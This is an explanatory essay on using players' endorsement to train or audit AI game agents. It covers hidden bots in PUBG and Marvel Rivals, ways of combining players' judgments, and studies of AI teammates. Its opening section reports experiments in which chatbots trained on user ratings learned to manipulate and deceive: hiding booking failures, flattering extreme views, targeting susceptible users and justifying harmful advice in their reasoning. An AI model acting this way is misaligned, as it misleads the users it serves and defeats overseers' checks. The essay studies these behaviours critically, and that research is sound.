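The experiments on this problem used chatbots and simulated users, not games. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Their main chatbot, based on Llama-3-8B, had already had safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, it learned to win ratings by harmful means in all four settings:

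- As a life coach, it encouraged bad habits that users wanted an excuse to continue.
- As a booking assistant, it hid technical failures by claiming success or by talking users out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- In political conversations, it agreed with users however extreme their views were.

The advice setting comes closest to rewarding later approval, because the simulated users acted on the advice before giving some of their ratings. Those who chose the harmful option had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

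In the coaching setting, the researchers also tried a version in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and behaved properly with everyone else.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, improved the coaching chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to prevent the behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, but the booking assistant then stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect. The chatbots' written reasoning was not a reliable way to detect harmful advice, because they nearly always justified such advice as good for the user.

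However, such training does not always lead to manipulation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in versions of the coaching, advice and political settings, with half the users susceptible. In the coaching setting, larger models exploited susceptible users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), and some models earned high ratings while giving little harmful advice. In the other two settings, larger models exploited susceptible users more (0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics). Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit them. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain what the much larger models now in use would learn.

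Real people may also be harder to fool than simulated ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which trained models to compete for simulated audiences, notes that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that training on human feedback may reward manipulation, but finds limited evidence on how much more manipulative AI systems will become. It cites one study in which training with ten times as much computing power made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive.

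These experiments show that agents can learn through training to influence the source of their reward. They do not show an agent changing people's values over several months, as in the grinding example. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than training over one or two. An AI player would have more opportunities for influence than these chatbots did, because it can spend months with the same person and alter the world they play in.

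### Five ways to use endorsement or protect it

Developers who care about endorsement have at least five options, which they can combine:

| Option | Choice in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use endorsement as the reward | Grinding | The agent gains by changing the judge |
| Use endorsement as a limit | Depends on the main objective | Manipulated approval also passes |
| Remove the incentive to influence | Building | The agent may still change values by accident |
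| Require approval from earlier and later selves | Building | People lose changes that they would welcome only afterwards |
| Audit endorsement but never train on it | Depends on the training reward | The agent gets no guidance from endorsement |

Endorsement gives the agent the most guidance when it is used as a reward, including about good evenings that developers would never have thought of. Using it as a limit instead reduces the pressure to manipulate people, because the agent has no reason to raise approval beyond the required level.

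*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove an agent's incentive to influence "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A player's values are an example. The method gives the agent credit for the effects of its actions except those that work through the delicate part. On the castle server, developers would rate every evening by the values the player would have had if the AI player had done nothing. Grinding would still score 1 after the player had come to love it, so the AI player would gain nothing by changing the player's values.

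The agent might turn the player into a grinder anyway. If the castle needs a lot of stone, the most efficient plan may be to make the same trip to the quarry every evening, and a month of this may change what the player values. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if unintended effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad. They compare a system that meets this condition to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but survives random fumbling. Players' values may be less robust. Developers would also need a good model of how those values develop without the AI player, because experiments generally cannot isolate the relevant effects beyond a single step.

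A related method penalises the agent for shifting people's preferences too far. In simulations, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) found that recommenders with such a penalty stayed significantly closer to the shifts the paper defined as safe. Developers still have to decide which shifts are safe.

Pettigrew has suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people judge it beneficial both before and after it happens. Unlike ParetoUD, this test uses only the judgments of selves who actually exist. Helping to build passes the test because the player is a builder throughout and prefers building to an idle evening. Grinding fails because the earlier self objects. But Gothic vaulting with the same ratings would also fail, unless the player had said in advance that they wanted to try new things.

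Developers must also decide how far back from the evening to go for the player's earlier values. If they compare only with last week's values, the AI player could gradually lead someone into grinding, with each week's change small enough that the person would have approved of it the week before. If they always compare with values from the player's first week, they will judge what someone does after three years of play by the tastes that person had as a newcomer.

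*Auditing from outside.* Developers can train the AI player on something else, such as progress on the player's own projects, and use later endorsement only to check the result. The agent then has no direct incentive to manipulate the survey. Players whom the agent has changed will still say that all is well, so auditors need a judge whom it has not changed. They could show a summary of the month to builders who have never met the AI player, and who would presumably rate the grinding at about 1. A gap between that rating and the player's own 6 would show auditors where to look for manipulation.

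An audit must also look beyond averages. If an AI player treated 2% of players so badly that their later ratings fell by 5 points, the average would fall by only 0.1. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, detecting that drop takes about 9,800 answers per policy. Auditors should therefore look separately at players who seem easy to influence, and examine what the AI player did as well as how people felt about it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health. Measuring all this makes audits expensive, but narrower ones can mislead. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that tests using one measure in one environment missed the main pattern.

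An audit can become a reward if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose they audit 20 equally good versions of the AI player, where each score has a standard error of 0.1 points, and release the version with the highest score. On average, luck alone will make that version look about 0.19 points better than it is. If the versions differ in how much they change people's values, and the audit relies on the players' own ratings, this selection will also favour versions that win approval by changing players' values.

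## AI players among several people: whose endorsement counts

### AI opponents in *PUBG*

In 2020, *PUBG: Battlegrounds* began adding AI opponents to some matches. Experienced players had been eliminating newcomers early, and many newcomers left. The developers said openly that the bots were meant to help new players. *Interlopers or Catalysts?* (Yang, Wang and Qiu, 2026) uses the game's records to estimate the bots' effects.

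The bots are weaker than most people and hard to recognise. The study's *Online Appendices* measure skill by the distance from which a player typically eliminates an opponent. The bots' typical distance was under 3 virtual metres, and 92.5% of the human players had done better before the bots arrived.

The researchers followed 3,798 players for 36 weeks, from December 2019 to August 2020. They compared players who began to meet AI opponents with players who stayed in human-only matches. In outline, the model for player i in week t was

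log(yᵢₜ + 1) = β · AIᵢₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + controls,

where y is an outcome such as minutes played, and AIᵢₜ is 1 once the player has started meeting bots and 0 before. The term αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between players, and δₜ absorbs whatever affected everyone that week. The coefficient β is the estimated effect of the bots.

George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* (2026) reports that players who met AI opponents spent 49.3% more time in the game each week and 27.7% more time playing with friends. These percentages seem to be the coefficients multiplied by 100, since the appendices give 0.496 and 0.279 for a subsample with nearly all the players. That shortcut works only for small coefficients. The exact conversion is e^β − 1, which gives larger increases:

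| Weekly outcome | Reported increase | Exact conversion | Estimate without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 16.7% | 18% | 78% |
| Playtime | 49.3% | 64% | |
| Matches with friends | 8.8% | 9% | 83% |
| Time with friends | 27.7% | 32% | |

The last column comes from a Poisson model, which can handle weeks without play directly. Its results differ so much from the logarithmic model's because that model adds 1 to the minutes played, since zero has no logarithm. Going from no play to 20 minutes raises the outcome by log 21 ≈ 3.0, but the same change measured in hours would raise it by only 0.29. The estimated effect therefore depends on the unit, and none of the logarithmic model's percentages is reliable.

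The appendices also give the effect in minutes, a small increase of about 2.5 a week. That is large relative to the previous average for players who met bots, which was only about 3 minutes a week because most players had no recorded match in most weeks.

Some of the increase may not be due to the bots. A player can meet a bot for the first time only in a week when they play, so that week will show activity whether or not bots affect play. The share of matches played with friends rose by 33 percentage points in the week of the first AI match, but over the next eight weeks it was only 8 to 11 points above its earlier level. People who were about to play more, for example because of a lockdown, were also more likely to run into bots. Comparing similar players with each other lowered the playtime coefficient only slightly, to 0.45. Past play did not consistently predict who joined AI matches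 in the study, but it may not reveal a new burst of interest.

### A gentle way in, or a false belief

Yang and colleagues think the bots work by raising players' confidence. Because players usually can't tell which opponents are AI, they can take a win as a sign of their own skill and then feel able to contribute to a team of friends. The bots' effects on playtime and play with friends were stronger among novices.

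The records contain no measure of confidence, however. The researchers used elimination distance as a stand-in for players' belief in their own ability, and assists to teammates for their sense of responsibility. Both measures could improve simply because bots are easier to shoot.

The researchers interviewed ten players who had each played at least ten matches with bots and ten without. Several had expected the bots to be dull but found them surprisingly capable. One went into AI matches after a run of defeats because it was "nice to score easy kills". All ten said they would be more inclined to keep playing, and to team up with friends, after several matches with eliminations than after several without. The published excerpts do not cover whether players would still approve of their wins after learning which opponents were AI, which is the most important question for endorsement.

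On a favourable reading, the bots ease players into a hard game without deceiving them about its difficulty. The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* states that players knew some opponents were AI, though not which, and could choose modes with only human opponents. They could also identify the bots afterwards in the match records.

On an unfavourable reading, the bots build players' confidence on the false belief that they are beating people. Yang told George Mason University that if the AI is obviously artificial, the achievement may feel less valuable. If so, part of the effect depends on players not knowing something that would change their view, which rules out reflective endorsement. A player can know that a match contains some bots without knowing that five of their six eliminations were bots.

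Each reading may be right for some people. After seeing the match record, one novice may think the match was good practice, while another may be embarrassed at having boasted to friends. Developers could test this by showing a random half of players, after each match, how many of the opponents they eliminated were AI, and then asking all players whether they would like more matches like it.

They could also check whether the confidence lasts when players face human opponents. The appendices contain a hint that it may not. Players who tried AI matches and then moved to human-only ones showed almost no increase in time with friends (a coefficient of 0.03, against 0.26 for those who played only AI matches after the bots arrived). But the two groups were made up of different people, and those who moved to human-only matches may already have cared less about playing with friends.

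### Undisclosed bots in other games

Players of *Marvel Rivals* discovered soon after its launch that losing two casual matches in a row often led to a match against bots. The journalist Morgan Park (2025) tried it and got the same result, which he describes in *Games that try to sneak bots into multiplayer matches are automatically trash*. In these matches, four humans and two AI teammates faced six AI opponents, and the game penalised anyone who left, according to VideoGamer's *Marvel Rivals’ bot controversy exposed by players as NetEase forces AI opponents*. FRVR's *Marvel Rivals’ bot problem is getting worse* reports that players later complained of getting bots after a single loss.

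The timing fits a system designed to keep players from quitting, since the EA study found that they were most likely to leave after a losing streak, but it does not prove that this was NetEase's purpose. Park reported in 2025 that the company had never acknowledged the bots, whereas *PUBG*'s developers had announced theirs.

Park objected more to the deception than to the bots, calling it "dishonest, patronizing" and bad design, and quit the game over it. Park had no complaint about shooters that label their bots and use them only for practice or to fill empty places, such as *Counter-Strike 2* and *Halo Infinite*. Players were also angry when the bots in *Marvel Rivals* became harder to recognise. Robertson notes in *Marvel Rivals Players Are Furious Over "Deceitful" Attempts To Make Bot Matches More Realistic* that many of the bots had previously worn no costumes, which gave them away.

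Gfinity Esports' *When Does Marvel Rivals Put Players in a Bot Lobby?* mentions other, more casual players who welcomed the short waits and easy targets, and suggests letting people opt out. Bots are harder to justify in ranked matches, because a rank is supposed to show how a player compares with other people. When bots appeared in the ranked mode of the shooter *FragPunk*, Pocket Tactics argued that a free win destroys the integrity of the competition.

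None of this shows how common each reaction is, because the people who post about bots are the ones who noticed and cared. The complaints do show that some players withdraw their approval when they find out, so developers can't assume that players who are satisfied with a hidden bot would stay satisfied if they learned about it.

### Four players and three rules

When players disagree, developers need a rule for combining their judgments. In an invented example, Ana and Ben are new to a shooter, Chloe plays regularly and Dan is a veteran. They rate three ways of using bots on a scale where 0 means no better or worse than having no bots. Ana wants to find out whether she can beat other people, while Ben just wants a relaxing evening.

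| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden bots, before disclosure | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Hidden bots, after disclosure | −2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 | −2 |
| Labelled bots in every match | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Labelled bots in a beginners' mode | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A sum rule picks the policy with the highest total rating. A worst-off rule picks the one whose lowest rating is highest. Under a veto rule, anyone can reject a policy they rate below 0, and the remaining policy with the highest total wins.

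All three rules select hidden bots before disclosure, but they give three different results afterwards. The sum still favours hidden bots because the other three players' approval outweighs Ana's objection. The worst-off rule puts labelled bots in every match, and the veto leads to the beginners' mode.

The sum rule assumes that a 5 from Ben means as much as a 5 from Ana. But Ben may use bigger numbers than the others for the same feelings. If we halve his ratings to correct for this, hidden bots and the beginners' mode tie at 5.5. The rule also rewards exaggeration, since Ana could get her way by rating hidden bots at −4.

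Enthusiasm is less likely to sway the result under the worst-off rule, but the rule can favor a small gain for the worst-off player over larger losses for others. Choosing labelled bots in every match instead of the beginners' mode lowers Ana and Ben's combined score by 3 points and raises Chloe and Dan's by 2. One player who dislikes everything could also decide the outcome for everyone else.

A veto protects Ana completely, but it becomes unworkable in large groups. If each of 100 strangers in a match independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a policy, the chance that nobody objects is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. ParetoUD gives a similar veto to each set of values that one person might come to hold, and it also tends to permit nothing.

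Developers could instead let people choose between modes. If Ben can choose a mode with hidden bots, after being told how it works, and Ana can choose one without them, neither preference has to override the other. This is probably the best solution when there are enough players to fill both modes. It works less well for a group of friends who want to play together, or on a castle server where everyone shares the same landscape.

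### Opponents and bystanders

When an AI teammate helps one person win, another person often loses. Suppose it helps Ana beat a human team. If its reward is Ana's later endorsement, it has no reason to consider the people she beat. Players accept that they may lose when they enter a match, so losing is not in itself a harm, and many would endorse a fair defeat. But they might not endorse a defeat if they knew the AI had arranged it because Ana seemed about to quit. To judge the match, they and Ana would both need facts that perhaps only the developers have.

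Some of the people an AI player affects never get a survey. Suppose the AI player on the castle server strips a quarry to finish the great hall. The four builders who played with it rate the evening at +2 each. Three people on the other side of the map, who had been saving the marble for a bridge, would rate it at −3 each. A survey of the four builders gives a total of +8, but the total for all seven people is 8 − 9 = −1.

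Developers could also send the survey to the bridge builders, whom they can identify from server logs. That wouldn't work for a player's partner who ate dinner alone, or for someone who visited the server, found the marble gone and never came back. Developers could ask players how the evening affected people at home, although players may not know or may prefer not to say. To account for people they can't reach either way, developers would need fixed limits on what the agent may do, such as requiring it to leave enough marble for others.

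### Collective traps

Even if everyone affected by an activity says they are glad to have taken part, they may all wish it did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues showed this for social media. People may value using a platform because everyone else uses it, and still prefer that nobody used it.

The experiment involved more than 1,000 American college students. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Product market traps in social media*. The students said how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, or how much they would pay to have it gone. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told them that they might later get a randomly chosen offer, and only if their answers implied that they would accept it. These are the average values that users placed on four weeks of each platform:

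| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone gives it up | $55 | $47 |
| The student gives it up, and researchers ask the other participants on campus to do the same | $39 | $37 |
| All participants on campus give it up together | −$24 | −$6 |

A developer who asked only the first question would conclude that TikTok was worth $55 to the average user. But the same users would have paid $24 to switch it off for everyone, themselves included. If we treat the amounts as comparable, we can work out what it costs a user to be left out:

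(nobody uses it) − (everyone else uses it) = 24 + 55 = $79.

Being the only person on campus without TikTok is thus $79 worse than no one on campus having it. Using TikTok recovers $55 of that loss, so it is worth using, but the person is still $24 worse off than if no one had it. Nonusers wanted the platforms gone even more than users did. Among them, 83% would have paid something to switch off TikTok on campus, and 56% to switch off Instagram.

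Users who wanted a platform gone most often said they still used it for fear of missing out. This was the main reason given by 76% of such users for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Only 5% of participants would have preferred a world without Maps, the comparison app, which has no social side.

The shares depend on how the question is asked. Judging by their payments, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. The participants were also college students, who may be unusually concerned about what their friends are doing. And giving up an app for four weeks is different from never having had it.

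Nobody has run this experiment on an AI player, but a game could easily contain such a trap. Suppose the AI player on the castle server organises a raid every night for four friends. They are tired of raiding, so each is 1 point worse off when all four take part than when nobody does. But a friend who stays out while the other three raid is 4 points worse off, so each gains 3 points by joining the others. If asked the next day, they may sincerely say they were right to come.

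The methods described earlier for finding out what players endorse could miss this. A personal setting that stops invitations after ten o'clock would find no takers, since anyone who used it would be left out. Randomly removing the AI player for individual friends would make them miserable and make the raids look valuable. Two questions asked together would reveal the trap:

- "If the nightly raids continue, do you want to take part?"
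- "Would you want us to stop the raids for everyone on this server for four weeks, including you?"

Someone who answers yes to both is probably caught in one. Developers should also ask the second question of people on the server who don't raid. They could then stop the raids on some randomly chosen servers to see whether people are pleased.

The same doubt applies to the extra time that *PUBG* players spent with friends. They may have enjoyed the company, or some may have felt obliged to play because their friends were playing. An agent rewarded for individual endorsement could even create this pressure by telling each of four friends that the other three are already online.

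### What people want from an AI teammate

People's opinions of AI teammates depend less on performance than one might expect. Several studies use *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with a bot that followed hand-written rules and with one trained by reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. Teams scored about equally well with either bot, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one and generally viewed the learned one negatively. They found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team did well, according to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*.

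*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), however, found that some learned bots were among the best-liked teammates. Each of 241 people played four games of *Hanabi* with one bot and four with another, out of eight types, then rated both. The researchers also looked for measures of a bot's behaviour that would predict its ratings, so that developers could screen bots before testing them on people. The game score was a weak predictor. The best measures had correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with the ratings, so each accounted for 4% to 25% of the variation. Visibly bad moves, such as throwing away a card that the team could have played, lowered ratings the most.

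Such measures are useful for screening but risky as a reward. A bot trained to avoid moves that look bad would also avoid good moves that people don't understand, and might learn to hide its mistakes. It is still necessary to ask people directly, and researchers are developing better questions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) used data from 409 people to validate two questionnaires, on how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team. In one of its studies, 94 people played *Hanabi* with another person and with two different bots, so the same scales can compare human and AI partners.

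People's interests conflict more in *Coins*, the game that McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) used in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. Two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. Any coin earns the collector 1 point, but if it is the other player's colour, that player loses 2 points. The researchers trained selfish agents and agents that also valued the other player's score. They then made a clumsy version of each by replacing half its moves with random ones.

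In the first two of three studies, 200 people played one-minute rounds with all four agents and said which they preferred. In the third, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. People earned money for their points, so this choice affected their earnings.

In all three studies, participants' impressions of the agents predicted their preferences better than the participants' own scores did. In the study with a real choice, scores accounted for about 10% of the variation and impressions for 24%. Each extra point of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose to play with the agent again. Perceived competence made no clear difference to that choice, and in the studies of stated preferences, participants tended to prefer agents they saw as less competent. This may be because a skilful selfish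 agent takes more of a person's coins than a clumsy one. One participant wrote of "anger and hatred towards this green character".

McKee and colleagues conclude that stated and revealed preferences corresponded closely, which is encouraging for developers who rely on surveys. But different people took part in the two kinds of study, so the results show that the same qualities mattered in both, without showing that individuals' choices matched their stated preferences. Participants also chose after a minute of play, so their choices reveal whether they wanted another minute with an agent, which may differ from their considered judgment after a month.

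Warmth has another drawback as a target. Some participants felt guilty about taking coins from the generous agents, and a few thought the agents were too nice. An agent that maximised perceived warmth might let people exploit it, or be friendly to its teammate while treating everyone else badly. These experiments could not detect the second problem because each involved only one person and one partner at a time. Nor do they show what three friends would think of an artificial teammate that was noticeably warmer to one of them.

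### AI teammates in commercial games

Krafton's public test of PUBG Ally teamed each person with one AI character, called Ella (Таран, 2026, *PUBG Launches Beta Testing for New Ally Duo Mode Featuring AI Companion*). Unlike the opponents that *PUBG* added in 2020, Ella is openly artificial, so players know from the start that they are judging an AI.

Public accounts of the test include no figures on how players rated Ella, how often they came back, or whether they would have preferred a human partner. Players have complained about the AI teammates in *Marvel Rivals*, but there are no published ratings of them either. The evidence on AI teammates therefore comes almost entirely from short experiments in simple games.

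A later test could fill much of the gap with little effort. Krafton could ask Ella's partners about a particular match a week afterwards, and ask the people Ella eliminated the same question. It could also ask both groups whether they would want the mode to exist if, without it, their friends would be playing with them. A player might enjoy Ella's company every evening and still miss the friend they used to play with, who now plays with their own Ella.
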